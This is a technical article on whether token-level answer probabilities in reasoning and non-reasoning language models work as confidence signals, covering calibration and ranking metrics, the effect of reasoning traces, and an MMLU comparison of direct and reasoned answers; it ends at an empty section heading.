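# Answer probabilities as confidence signals in reasoning and non-reasoning models

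## What an answer probability is and how its reliability is measured

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the next token comes from that distribution. The answer probability is the probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer, given everything before them. Obtaining it takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the token probabilities to generate the answer. Selective answering treats this probability as the chance that the answer is correct. The system answers when the probability passes some threshold, and otherwise abstains or hands the question to a person.

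An answer probability is a model's estimate of how likely the answer's tokens are to come next, and it matches the chance that the answer is correct only to the extent that training has made it do so. Research up to about 2024 found that the two matched fairly well in some models and badly in others. Since then, it has become common for models to write a reasoning trace before they answer, sometimes thousands of tokens long, and multimodal models now do this for questions about images. The answer probability then depends on the trace as well as the question, so its usefulness as a confidence signal is again an open question.

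### From logits to a probability

For each token $y$ in the vocabulary $V$, and for the preceding text $x$, the network outputs a raw score called a logit, $L(y;x)$, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp L(y;x)}{\sum_{z \in V} \exp L(z;x)}$$

For example, a model answering a question with four lettered options might assign logits of 2.0 to A, 4.0 to B, 1.0 to C and 0.5 to D at the position where the letter belongs. Their exponentials are 7.39, 54.60, 2.72 and 1.65, which sum to about 66.4. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 0.11 for A, 0.82 for B, 0.04 for C and 0.02 for D. The model answers B, with an answer probability of 0.82.

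That calculation ignores the rest of the vocabulary. If all the other tokens the model might have opened with, such as "The", together add another 5.0 to the sum, the probability of B drops to 0.77. Researchers use both versions. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, used the full vocabulary. They let each model respond, searched the response for the first option letter, and recorded that letter's probability. Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, a study of multimodal models, normalised over the option letters alone. The two versions give nearly the same probability unless the model departs from the requested format.

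With only two options, and normalising over those two, the softmax depends on a single quantity, the answer-logit difference:

$$P(B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-(L_B - L_A)\right)}$$

The sign of the logit difference gives the choice, and its size gives the strength of the preference. A difference of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88, a difference of 5 to 0.993, and a difference of 10 to 0.99995. So a preference can double in strength, from 5 to 10, while the probability rises by less than 0.01. Because of this crowding near 1, called saturation, Dang and colleagues convert probabilities back to log-odds (which equal the logit difference when there are two options) before combining them with other signals.

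Logits are often divided by a constant $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. This makes the distribution flatter when $T$ is above 1 and sharper when it is below 1. At $T = 2.5$, B's probability in the example above falls from 0.82 to 0.50. B is still the top choice, so confidence falls but accuracy doesn't change.

### Answers longer than one token

A dog breed or a short phrase takes several tokens, and each has its own probability. Someone has to decide how to squeeze these into one number. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, a study of vision-language models, use three standard recipes. Write the answer as $y_1, \dots, y_L$ and let $x$ stand for everything before it. The sequence probability multiplies the token probabilities:

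$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

Perplexity takes the average log-probability per token and exponentiates its negative, so that lower values mean more confidence:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)\right)$$

Mean token entropy looks at the whole distribution at each position, including the tokens the model did not choose:

$$\overline{H} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[-\sum_{v \in V} P(v \mid y_{<l}, x)\log P(v \mid y_{<l}, x)\right]$$

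Entropy can distinguish cases that the other two measures treat as equal. When the top token has a probability of 0.6, the entropy is 0.67 nats if one other token has the remaining 0.4, but 2.15 nats if forty other tokens have 0.01 each.

Length matters because a product of numbers below 1 shrinks with every factor. One token at 0.9 gives a sequence probability of 0.9, and four tokens at 0.9 give 0.66, although each token is equally probable. Perplexity removes that penalty (it is 1.11 in both cases) by averaging over tokens, but this can hide an uncertain token among near-certain ones. For example, if the first token of a breed name determines the breed and has probability 0.5, and three more tokens at 0.99 complete the spelling, the perplexity is 1.20, compared with 2.0 for a one-token answer at 0.5.

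Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, grouped the outputs of two text-only base models by length and measured how well each score ranked good outputs above bad ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is random. The result for sequence probability fell from 0.71 for outputs of one or two characters to 0.26 for outputs of more than 210. The result for perplexity, which normalises by length, fell by the same amount. Some of the drop may come from the kind of task, because long outputs in that benchmark are disproportionately maths solutions, translations and summaries. Task type probably doesn't explain all of it, since the result for a score based on agreement between samples was 0.64 for the shortest outputs and 0.63 for the longest.

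The probability of a correct answer can also be split between strings that mean the same thing. As Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris" or "It's Paris". Lettered options avoid both problems, which is one reason so much of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions.

### Three ways of getting an answer

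Most of the comparisons that matter here involve three settings, all of which Welch and colleagues include in their experiment. In the first, called a direct answer, the prompt tells the model to reply with only its final answer, between two tags. In the second, called chain-of-thought prompting, the same model is also told to think step by step and write its thoughts down before answering. The third uses a reasoning model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a sibling of the first model that its developers trained to write a reasoning trace without being told to. It gets the prompt without the step-by-step instruction.

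On MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about figures, the final answer averages about one and a half tokens in every setting. The trace before it averages 168 tokens for the prompted model and 1,373 for the reasoning model. Welch and colleagues compute the answer probability over the final answer only, so their readout point (the place in the output where they measure the probability) comes after any trace. Other studies also measure the probability before the trace begins or partway through it.

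The second and third settings support different conclusions. A direct answer and a prompted one come from the same weights, so any change in the answer probability must come from the text in the context. A reasoning model also has different weights, so a change from the direct answer's probability could come from the trace, the extra training, or both. The next section covers why a trace would change what the answer probability means.

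In a multimodal model, a vision encoder, which is a separate network, turns the image into a sequence of vectors. A small connecting module, which Dang and colleagues call a "lightweight bridge", converts those vectors into a form the language model can process alongside the tokens of the question. The formulas are then the same as for text, except that $x$ includes both the image and the words.

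### Calibration and ranking are different things

Answer probabilities can be reliable in two senses, and can have either without the other. They are calibrated if they match how often the answers are correct, so that 80% of answers given a probability of 0.8 are right. They have good ranking quality if correct answers score higher than wrong ones, whatever the absolute values. The table shows two invented sets of scores for the same ten invented answers, seven of which are correct.

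| Answer | Correct? | Flat score | Crowded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 2 | yes | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| 3 | yes | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 4 | yes | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 5 | yes | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 6 | yes | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 7 | yes | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| 8 | no | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 9 | no | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| 10 | no | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The flat score is perfectly calibrated, since it gives every answer 70% and 70% of them are right, but it is useless for deciding which answers to trust. The crowded score is poorly calibrated, since it gives every answer at least 90%, including three that are wrong. Yet accepting only answers above 0.925 keeps all seven correct ones and excludes every error. Finding that threshold requires questions with known answers. With a calibrated score, the threshold follows directly from the acceptable risk, so accepting only answers above 0.95 keeps the risk on each one below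 5%.

### The metrics

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses calibration into one number. It sorts answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\right|$$

The flat score has an ECE of 0. With ten bins of equal width, all the crowded scores fall in the top bin, where confidence averages 0.945 and accuracy is 0.70, so their ECE is 0.245. With five bins of two answers each, it is 0.287. The ECE therefore depends on how the answers are binned. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions in each, as do Plaut and colleagues.

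The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It needs no bins, but it combines calibration and ranking in one number. Lower is better, so the flat score (0.210) does better than the crowded score (0.250), even though the flat score does not separate correct answers from wrong ones.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures ranking alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The seven correct and three wrong answers make 21 such pairs. The crowded score ranks the correct answer higher in every pair, for an AUROC of 1, while the flat score ties in every pair, for 0.5. If answer 8, which is wrong, had a crowded score of 0.955 instead of 0.92, it would rank above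 three correct answers, and the AUROC would be 18/21, or 0.86.

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) measures ranking by simulating abstention. Throw out the least confident answer, then the next, and so on, and plot the average quality of what remains. Then compare the area under that curve with the areas for random rejection and for an oracle that throws out the wrong answers first. In the notation of *Why Don't You Know?* (2026):

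$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{unc} - \mathrm{AUC}_{rnd}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{oracle} - \mathrm{AUC}_{rnd}}$$

A perfect ranking has a PRR of 1, a random ranking has a PRR of 0, and a ranking worse than random has a negative PRR. PRR values from different papers may not be comparable. *ReDAct* (2026), for instance, computes PRR only until half the answers have been rejected, because extreme rejection can inflate the quality figures. In the example with answer 8 moved up to 0.955, the same scores give a PRR of 0.78 when averaged over the whole curve and 0.56 when the curve stops at half.

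The risk-coverage curve comes closest to showing how a deployed system performs in use. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. With the crowded score, the risk is 0 up to 70% coverage, 12.5% at 80% coverage and 30% when the system answers everything. With the flat score, the system can only answer everything, at a risk of 30%, or answer nothing.

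Many papers summarise this curve by the area under it. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that this gives far too much weight to confident errors. One wrong answer at the very top of the ranking means a risk of 100% at the lowest coverage. They propose dividing the accepted errors by the number of all questions, accepted or not, and they call the resulting area AUGRC (area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, lower is better). When every answer is simply right or wrong, the definition works out to

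$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = \mathrm{acc}\,(1-\mathrm{acc})(1-\mathrm{AUROC}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\mathrm{acc})^2$$

Under this formula, AUGRC can fall, which counts as an improvement, even when the confidence score gets worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model with 60% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.80 has an AUGRC of 0.128. If reasoning raises its accuracy to 80% but lowers its AUROC to 0.70, its AUGRC falls to 0.068. That may be a fair summary for somebody running the system, because fewer errors get through, but it is misleading as evidence about the confidence score. Reasoning often raises accuracy, so anyone comparing direct with reasoned answers needs to know which metrics would change even if the distributions of scores for right answers and for wrong answers each stayed the same.

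| Metric | Flat score | Crowded score | If only accuracy rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.245 | moves, up or down |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.250 | moves |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | stays |
| PRR | 0 | 1 | mostly stays |
| AUGRC | 0.150 | 0.045 | moves |

ECE can change with accuracy even when a model's confidence stays the same. A model that gives every answer a probability of about 0.945 has an ECE of 0.245 at 70% accuracy and 0.045 at 90%. Overconfident models therefore look better calibrated as they get more questions right, while underconfident ones look worse. Welch and colleagues call PRR largely invariant to accuracy and make it their main metric for that reason. Even AUROC can shift with accuracy in practice, because the questions that a better model newly gets right are unlikely to be a random sample, so the remaining errors may be harder or easier to detect than the earlier ones.

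These metrics apply to any confidence score, including the three main alternatives to the answer probability. Consistency is the share of answers that agree with the most common one when several are sampled for the same question. Self-reported confidence is the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked in a follow-up prompt whether its answer is correct. Verbalised confidence is a confidence level the model writes out, such as "80%".

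### What was known before 2025

Worries about calibration predate current language models. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that newer networks were less well calibrated than older ones, even though they made fewer classification errors, and that rescaling by a single temperature was often the most effective fix. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that T5, then a strong question-answering model, was not well calibrated either.

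In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues got more encouraging results from Anthropic models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. These models had only been pretrained, which means trained to predict the next token of a huge body of text. On multiple-choice questions from many sources, the largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt. Good calibration required showing the model the lettered options before it chose, and replacing one option with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration.

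Pretrained models plausibly behave this way because pretraining tends to find easy reductions in training loss. If a model puts 70% on its answers to some group of questions but is right on 60% of them, it can lower its loss by shifting a little probability away from those answers. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of that kind can reduce its loss.

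Developers rarely release a model without first fine-tuning it to follow instructions, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people prefer. The argument about training loss no longer applies after this fine-tuning. Kadavath and colleagues found that models fine-tuned this way looked very miscalibrated, though a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the same pattern in a much larger model. The pretrained GPT-4 was "highly calibrated" on a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test spanning 57 subjects, but post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

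*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) gave some reason to think that calibration keeps improving as models get bigger. On US medical licensing questions, GPT-4 answers with a probability of about 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. But this comparison covers only two models. Plaut and colleagues tested 14 models fine-tuned for chat on five text-only question sets. They found that most were clearly overconfident and that accuracy had no significant correlation with expected calibration error (ECE) (r = −0.21).

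Ranking quality, by contrast, rose with accuracy across the same 14 models (r = 0.83), from an AUROC of 0.52 for Falcon 7B, barely above guessing, to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo. Fine-tuning seemed to have distorted the probabilities but kept much of their order, as in the crowded column of the ten-answer table. Answer probabilities needed rescaling, but they were still fairly useful because they ranked most right answers above most wrong ones, especially in the better models. This evidence came mainly from direct answers to text-only questions, and later sections show what has changed with reasoning traces and images.

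## What the probability refers to once reasoning is in the context

The probability of a reasoned answer depends on the trace before it. The model samples each token of that trace, so it could have written many other traces, and another might have led to a different answer.

### One trace and the average over traces

Call the question $x$, the trace $r$ and the final answer $a$. The model first writes a trace, with probability $p(r \mid x)$, and then an answer, with probability $p(a \mid x, r)$. The overall chance that it ends on a particular answer is an average over all the traces it might write, weighted by how likely each one is:

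$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)$$

A single reasoned run gives only $p(a \mid x, r)$, for the one trace it happened to produce.

Take a question with two options, A and B. Suppose 70% of traces conclude A and 30% conclude B, and each leaves a probability of 0.99 on its own conclusion. The average for A is then

$$p(A \mid x) = 0.70 \times 0.99 + 0.30 \times 0.01 = 0.696$$

Yet every run gives its own answer a probability of 0.99, including the runs that answer B. On a second question, where the traces split 95 to 5, every run also reports 0.99 for its own answer, but the probability of the more common answer, averaged over all runs, is 0.941. Seeing one run of each question therefore doesn't reveal that the model's answers vary far more on the first.

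The average is the right number for only some purposes. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes response calibration, which compares confidence with the correctness of one sampled response, from capability calibration, which compares it with the model's expected accuracy over all the responses it might give. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) ties the two targets to when confidence is read. Confidence read before the reasoning trace can only estimate the chance that the model will solve the question, while confidence read after the trace should estimate whether this particular answer is right.

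A user who has one answer wants the second of these. If A is correct in the 70/30 example, the model's expected accuracy is 0.696, but a run that answered B is wrong, and neither 0.696 nor 0.99 describes its chance of being correct. A trace is evidence about the answer it produced, and a good confidence score would use that evidence, for instance by being lower when a step is shaky. So the objection to $p(a \mid x, r)$ has to be that it depends on the trace in the wrong way, not just that it depends on the trace.

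The probability of a direct answer is a third quantity. The $p(a \mid x)$ in the formula is for a model that always reasons before it answers, whereas a direct answer comes from the same weights under a different instruction. The two probabilities need not match. For example, a model asked for 17 × 24 with no working might assign 408 a probability of 0.5, yet reach 408 in nearly every trace when it reasons first.

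### Why sampling helps, and when it doesn't

Each fresh run draws a new trace from $p(r \mid x)$, so the share of runs that answer A is an unbiased estimate of $p(A \mid x)$. In the 70/30 example, the standard error of this share is about 0.15 with ten runs and 0.05 with a hundred. Consistency applies the same estimate in practice, using the share of runs that give the most common answer. It tends to be slightly too high in small samples, because the answer is chosen for being the most common in those same runs.

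Some methods sample several runs and average the log-probability that each run gave to its own answer. Welch and colleagues note that these scores don't measure disagreement between runs. In the example, each run's negative log-probability is about $-\ln 0.99 = 0.01$ whichever answer it reached, so the 70/30 question and the 95/5 question get about the same score however many runs are sampled.

Even a perfect estimate of the average only measures how much the traces disagree. If every trace misreads a digit in an image the same way, they will all reach the same wrong answer, and the average will also be 0.99. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call such cases self-consistent errors. They looked for questions on which a text-only model gave the same wrong answer in its default response and in all 15 further samples. Larger models made far fewer other errors, but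 about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. A score based on agreement between samples can't detect these errors, almost by definition, and its AUROC on them was around 0.5 or lower. A second model may help, since Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions that produced self-consistent errors in Qwen2.5-14B.

The average can also be too low. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 responses per question from pretrained models that reasoned through grade-school maths problems. The most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was well below 100%, so the models were underconfident by this measure. When a model's mistakes are scattered across different answers, its most common answer will often be reliable even though only a modest share of the samples agree on it.

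### Lower entropy is not the same as overconfidence

Entropy gives a more general way to describe what the trace does. Let $H(A \mid X)$ be the average uncertainty about which answer the model will give, for someone who has seen only the question, and $H(A \mid X, R)$ the average uncertainty for someone who has also read the trace. Then

$$H(A \mid X, R) \le H(A \mid X)$$

This is a standard theorem, which *The Information Complexity of Decision Trees* (2026) lists among the basic properties of entropy under the name "conditioning reduces entropy". The difference between the two sides is the conditional mutual information:

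$$I(A; R \mid X) = H(A \mid X) - H(A \mid X, R)$$

The drop in entropy measures how much information the trace gives about the answer. In the 70/30 example, entropy falls from 0.614 to 0.056 nats, a drop of 0.558. In the 95/5 example, it falls by only 0.168 nats because the answer was less uncertain before the trace.

The inequality holds on average, but an individual trace can raise the entropy. Suppose nine traces in ten give A a probability of 0.95, while the tenth reveals a difficulty and leaves A and B at 0.5 each. The average probability for A is 0.905, which has an entropy of 0.314 nats. The nine traces lower the entropy to 0.199, and the tenth raises it to 0.693. The mean over traces is 0.248, which is below 0.314, as the theorem requires.

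The theorem also doesn't imply that a reasoned answer will be more confident than a direct one, because both sides of the inequality describe the same reasoning process. A model could assign 0.95 to a direct answer, then become less confident when it reasons and finds two plausible readings of the image.

Singal (2026), in *When Thinking Hurts*, applies the entropy argument to vision-language models and notes that a trace that fully commits to an answer leaves almost no entropy to measure. On yes/no questions about whether an object appears in a picture, answer entropy was no better than chance at detecting false "yes" answers from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking (AUROC 0.49). It worked moderately well for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking (0.72), which also writes traces. These figures are rough because each model made only about 35 such errors, but the contrast suggests that writing a trace doesn't by itself eliminate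 the signal.

In the formula above, $A$ is whatever answer the model gives, and a trace can reveal a great deal about that answer while leading away from the correct one. The mutual information therefore does not measure how much the reasoning helped. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) does define the usefulness of a trace in a similar way, but with the correct answer in the formula. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) states as a proposition that a fall in answer entropy does not by itself imply that the correct answer has become more probable. Suppose a model starts with 0.6 on the correct answer and 0.4 on a wrong one. One trace raises the correct answer to 0.99, and another raises the wrong answer to 0.99. Entropy falls from 0.673 to 0.056 nats in both cases.

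Low entropy is not a fault in itself. Someone who works out that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68 should be nearly certain that 17 × 24 is 408, and so should a model that writes down those steps. If every run gives its answer a probability of 0.99, that probability is perfectly calibrated when 99% of runs are right and overconfident by 0.19 when 80% are. The entropy is the same in both cases, so calibration depends on how often the traces go wrong. However, a score of 0.99 on every run can't rank right answers above wrong ones, whatever the accuracy.

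### Predicting the text or the truth

The usual argument that something does go wrong starts from the fact that language models learn to predict text. After a trace that ends "so the length is 3 inches", the stated answer is nearly always "3 inches", because people who write out their working then state the conclusion they reached. Even if the true length were different, a perfect predictor with access to it would give "3 inches" a high probability, just as a teacher who has read a pupil's mistaken working can predict the pupil's mistaken answer.

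Welch and colleagues illustrate this with a question whose correct answer is 2 inches. The model answers 3 inches with and without reasoning. Its probability for that answer climbs sharply as the trace converges on 3, and it ends up higher than the probability of the same answer given directly. They call the effect implicit answer conditioning: the answer probability rises because the trace already points to that answer, right or wrong. (A later section covers experiments that alter the trace to test this.)

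Taken strictly, though, the argument is too broad. A direct answer is also predicted text, but pretrained models can be well calibrated when they answer directly. This is probably because the answer that follows a question in the training text is usually correct, so predicting the text is much the same as predicting the correct answer.

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that this kind of calibration also requires the model to be able to predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed. This is easy when the question asks for the capital of France but hard for a long maths problem, where the model usually can't predict its conclusion before doing the working. To test the idea, they trained small add-ons to pretrained models of five sizes. Each add-on predicted its model's distribution of answers directly from a maths question. Calibration was good where this prediction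 was easy. In a larger set of over 650 experiments, pretrained models were mostly well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but poorly calibrated on maths when they reasoned first.

These experiments used agreement among samples as the confidence score, so they are evidence about the average over traces and don't show that the probability from a single run is too high. But they do suggest why the average can't be read from the probability at any single point in a run. The model often can't predict where its reasoning will lead before the trace begins, and the probability after the trace describes only the path that was taken.

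An answer probability can track the truth as long as the truth is the best available predictor of what the text will state next. Once a reasoning trace has stated a conclusion, that conclusion is a better predictor. If the trace ends undecided, for example with "2 or 3 inches, the edge is blurred", the probability can remain split. Doubt that came up halfway through and was not mentioned again has much less effect on the final probability.

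### The hypothesis lock-in model

Implicit answer conditioning only requires the trace to settle on an answer before the model states it. It could settle in the last sentence. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, make a stronger claim, which is that the model commits at the start and spends the rest of the trace supporting its first guess. Their "hypothesis lock-in" model has four premises:

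1. The model draws a first hypothesis, $h_0$, from the question alone. In a real language model, the opening tokens of the trace play this part.
2. It writes every later token in the light of $h_0$, so supporting tokens are likely and contradicting ones rare. As support piles up in the context, contradiction becomes rarer still.
3. Confidence rises with the share of the trace that supports $h_0$.
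4. The answer is right if and only if $h_0$ was right, and $h_0$ stays fixed.

A longer trace therefore raises confidence without changing accuracy. If the first guess is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, accuracy is $1 - \varepsilon$ at any trace length, so the overconfidence gap (average confidence minus accuracy) grows by as much as average confidence does. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, a rise in average confidence from 0.70 to 0.99 widens the gap from 0 to 0.29.

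Hiremath and Hiremath expect calibration error to fall as the reasoning budget grows, while early reasoning corrects surface errors, and then to rise once lock-in dominates. The expected fall contradicts the fourth premise, since reasoning can't correct anything if the first guess never changes. They describe their propositions as stylised and acknowledge that real models can revise a hypothesis partway through.

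How often a model keeps its first guess depends heavily on the task. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut text-only reasoning traces off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. Depending on the model, the answer never changed from the no-reasoning guess in 50% to 68% of multiple-choice questions, but in only 8% to 31% of maths problems with numeric answers. Their headline figure, that one model's answers changed in just 32% of queries, also includes a task of choosing a software tool, where answers almost never change.

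How often a model's answer changes over the trace also depends on how the model was trained. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers before and after the trace on multiple-choice questions about common sense, science and logic. The answers differed in 24% of cases for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned models, and 65% for distilled models, which learn by imitating the traces of a stronger reasoning model. In the distilled models, the probability of the final answer often jumped near the end of the trace, frequently at the last step. This is hard to reconcile with lock-in but consistent with implicit answer conditioning.

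An unchanged answer is weak evidence for lock-in, because the first guess on an easy question may be right. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1, a text-only reasoning model, using a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. On one question, the probe assigned over 90% to option B before the trace began, and that figure did not change as the model went through all four options three times. On another, the probe's confidence climbed to 90% only after the model had considered each choice. The same model may therefore rationalise on one question and work out its answer on another.

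A weaker version of the claim is that models lean towards their first view but can still move away from it. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) test this in *Martingale Score*, using the principle that a rational agent's current belief shouldn't predict the direction of its next change. They regress each change in belief on the belief before it. Rational updating would give a slope of zero, while a positive slope means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean. The slope was positive in 51 of 54 chain-of-thought setups, though usually small. On forecasting questions, it averaged 0.037 per reasoning step.

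A second language model measured these beliefs by reading the traces and scoring how strongly they favoured a view, so they are not answer probabilities. The questions were about forecasts, contested opinions and the acceptance of academic papers, which have no derivation to follow. The result is therefore good evidence of a lean in what models write on such questions, but only indirect evidence about maths or image questions. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports the opposite tendency, with models moving furthest from their prior beliefs as soon as the first experimental data arrive. But a model reasoning about a fixed question receives no new data.

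Growing confidence is not evidence of a lean. In the 70/30 example, the probability of A goes to 0.99 in 70% of runs and to 0.01 in the other 30%, so it still averages 0.696, as rational updating requires. But confidence in the final answer rises from 0.696 or less to 0.99 in every run. To demonstrate lock-in, a study has to show that models stick with wrong first guesses more than the evidence warrants.

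### The test of the lock-in model

Hiremath and Hiremath tested their model on 47 text-only "trap" questions, each designed to prompt a specific mistake. One example is whether all C are A if all A are B and all B are C. They used four prompts that called for increasing amounts of reasoning, then asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 1. Only Llama-3.1-8B completed all four levels, because they ran out of resources for the 70-billion-parameter model after the no-reasoning condition. The table shows the 8B model's results, with average confidence calculated from the accuracy and the gap.

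| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.954 | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Two or three sentences | 0.732 | 0.981 | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Step by step | 0.653 | 0.989 | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Several approaches, with checking | 0.739 | 0.984 | 0.245 | 0.015 |

The reported ECE rises and then falls, which is closer to an upside-down U than to the predicted shape, as Hiremath and Hiremath partly concede. But ECE averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy within bins, so it can't be smaller than the overall gap. The reported overall gap is 0.493, while the reported ECE is only 0.044. Both values can't be right for the same set of answers, so the ECE results are unusable as they stand.

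The other columns mostly count against lock-in. Accuracy rose from 0.461 to 0.739 between no reasoning and the most reasoning, and the gap halved. Under lock-in, accuracy should have stayed the same and the gap should never have narrowed. Confidence had little room to grow, since it was already 0.954 with no reasoning. Hiremath and Hiremath do point to the question about A, B and C, which Llama-3.1-8B got wrong with a stated confidence of 1.0 both without reasoning and after a brief trace. But those were separate runs, so the example shows a mistake shared across runs, which sampling doesn't catch, rather than one trace locking in a guess.

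Only 574 of the 1,368 responses were usable, and Hiremath and Hiremath warn that unsure responses may have been harder to score, which would inflate the apparent overconfidence. The test measured only verbalised confidence, not the probability of the answer tokens.

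## Direct and reasoned answers compared in text-only models

The simplest way to see how reasoning affects the answer probability is to ask a model the same question twice, once for the answer alone and once for reasoning followed by the answer. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, did this with seven models on more than 15,000 MMLU questions from 57 subjects.

In the direct prompt, Fu and colleagues told the model to reply with only the letter of its answer, in a fixed format. In the reasoning prompt, they told it to think step by step, in at least three steps, and then give the letter in the same format. Both prompts included the same worked example, about a car's average speed, but only the reasoning prompt showed the working. They took the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence.

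Reasoning raised accuracy, and in all seven models it raised the average probability of the chosen letter. This increase was highly significant in each model (p < 10⁻¹⁰), though with so many questions even a tiny increase would be. The calibration results are more informative. In the table, "same answer" means the questions on which a model chose the same letter under both prompts, and each cell gives the direct result first, then the reasoned one.

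| Model | ECE, all questions | ECE, same answer | Brier, all questions | Brier, same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 → 0.28 | 0.06 → 0.21 | 0.51 → 0.60 | 0.36 → 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.11 → 0.29 | 0.06 → 0.21 | 0.51 → 0.61 | 0.36 → 0.44 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.31 → 0.38 | 0.22 → 0.29 | 0.74 → 0.80 | 0.56 → 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.23 → 0.24 | 0.17 → 0.19 | 0.53 → 0.50 | 0.39 → 0.41 |
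| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.22 → 0.30 | 0.14 → 0.23 | 0.57 → 0.62 | 0.41 → 0.47 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 → 0.18 | 0.12 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.37 | 0.27 → 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 → 0.11 | 0.07 → 0.09 | 0.28 → 0.22 | 0.17 → 0.17 |

On all questions, ECE rose for five models and fell for the two from OpenAI. The Brier score rose for four and fell for three. (These Brier scores are too high to be the two-outcome kind defined earlier, which could hardly exceed 0.56 for a model with an ECE of 0.31. They fit the version that sums the squared error over all the options and runs from 0 to 2.)

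### Questions with the same answer under both prompts

Reasoning changes both a model's answers and its confidence in them, and a change in ECE over all the questions reflects both effects. On questions where a model gives the same answer under both prompts, its accuracy is also the same, so any change in calibration must come from the probabilities. On these questions, ECE rose for all seven models, and the Brier score rose for six and stayed the same for GPT-4o.

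This also explains most of GPT-4o's results. Its ECE fell from 0.13 to 0.11 over all questions but rose from 0.07 to 0.09 on those where its answer stayed the same. The overall improvement therefore most likely came from questions where reasoning corrected a wrong answer, which lowers the ECE of an overconfident model.

But some of the extra confidence on the same-answer questions is justified. Suppose a model gives every direct answer a probability of 0.70 and is right 70% of the time. When reasoning leads to the same letter, the direct answer is probably right more often, perhaps 80% of the time. On those questions 0.70 is too low, so a probability of 0.80 after reasoning would be an improvement, but 0.95 would be too high.

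The two Llama models clearly overshot, since their ECE more than tripled. GPT-4o's result is harder to interpret, because ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Its rise from 0.07 to 0.09 could mean that the model went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident, with little loss of calibration.

The results by subject are another reason to doubt that the models' extra confidence was justified. Confidence rose in nearly every subject, and the largest increases were mostly in the sciences, where reasoning also tended to improve accuracy. But in subjects such as history and moral disputes, reasoning barely changed accuracy and often lowered it, while the probability the models assigned to their wrong answers still rose considerably.

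### Wrong answers have more room to rise

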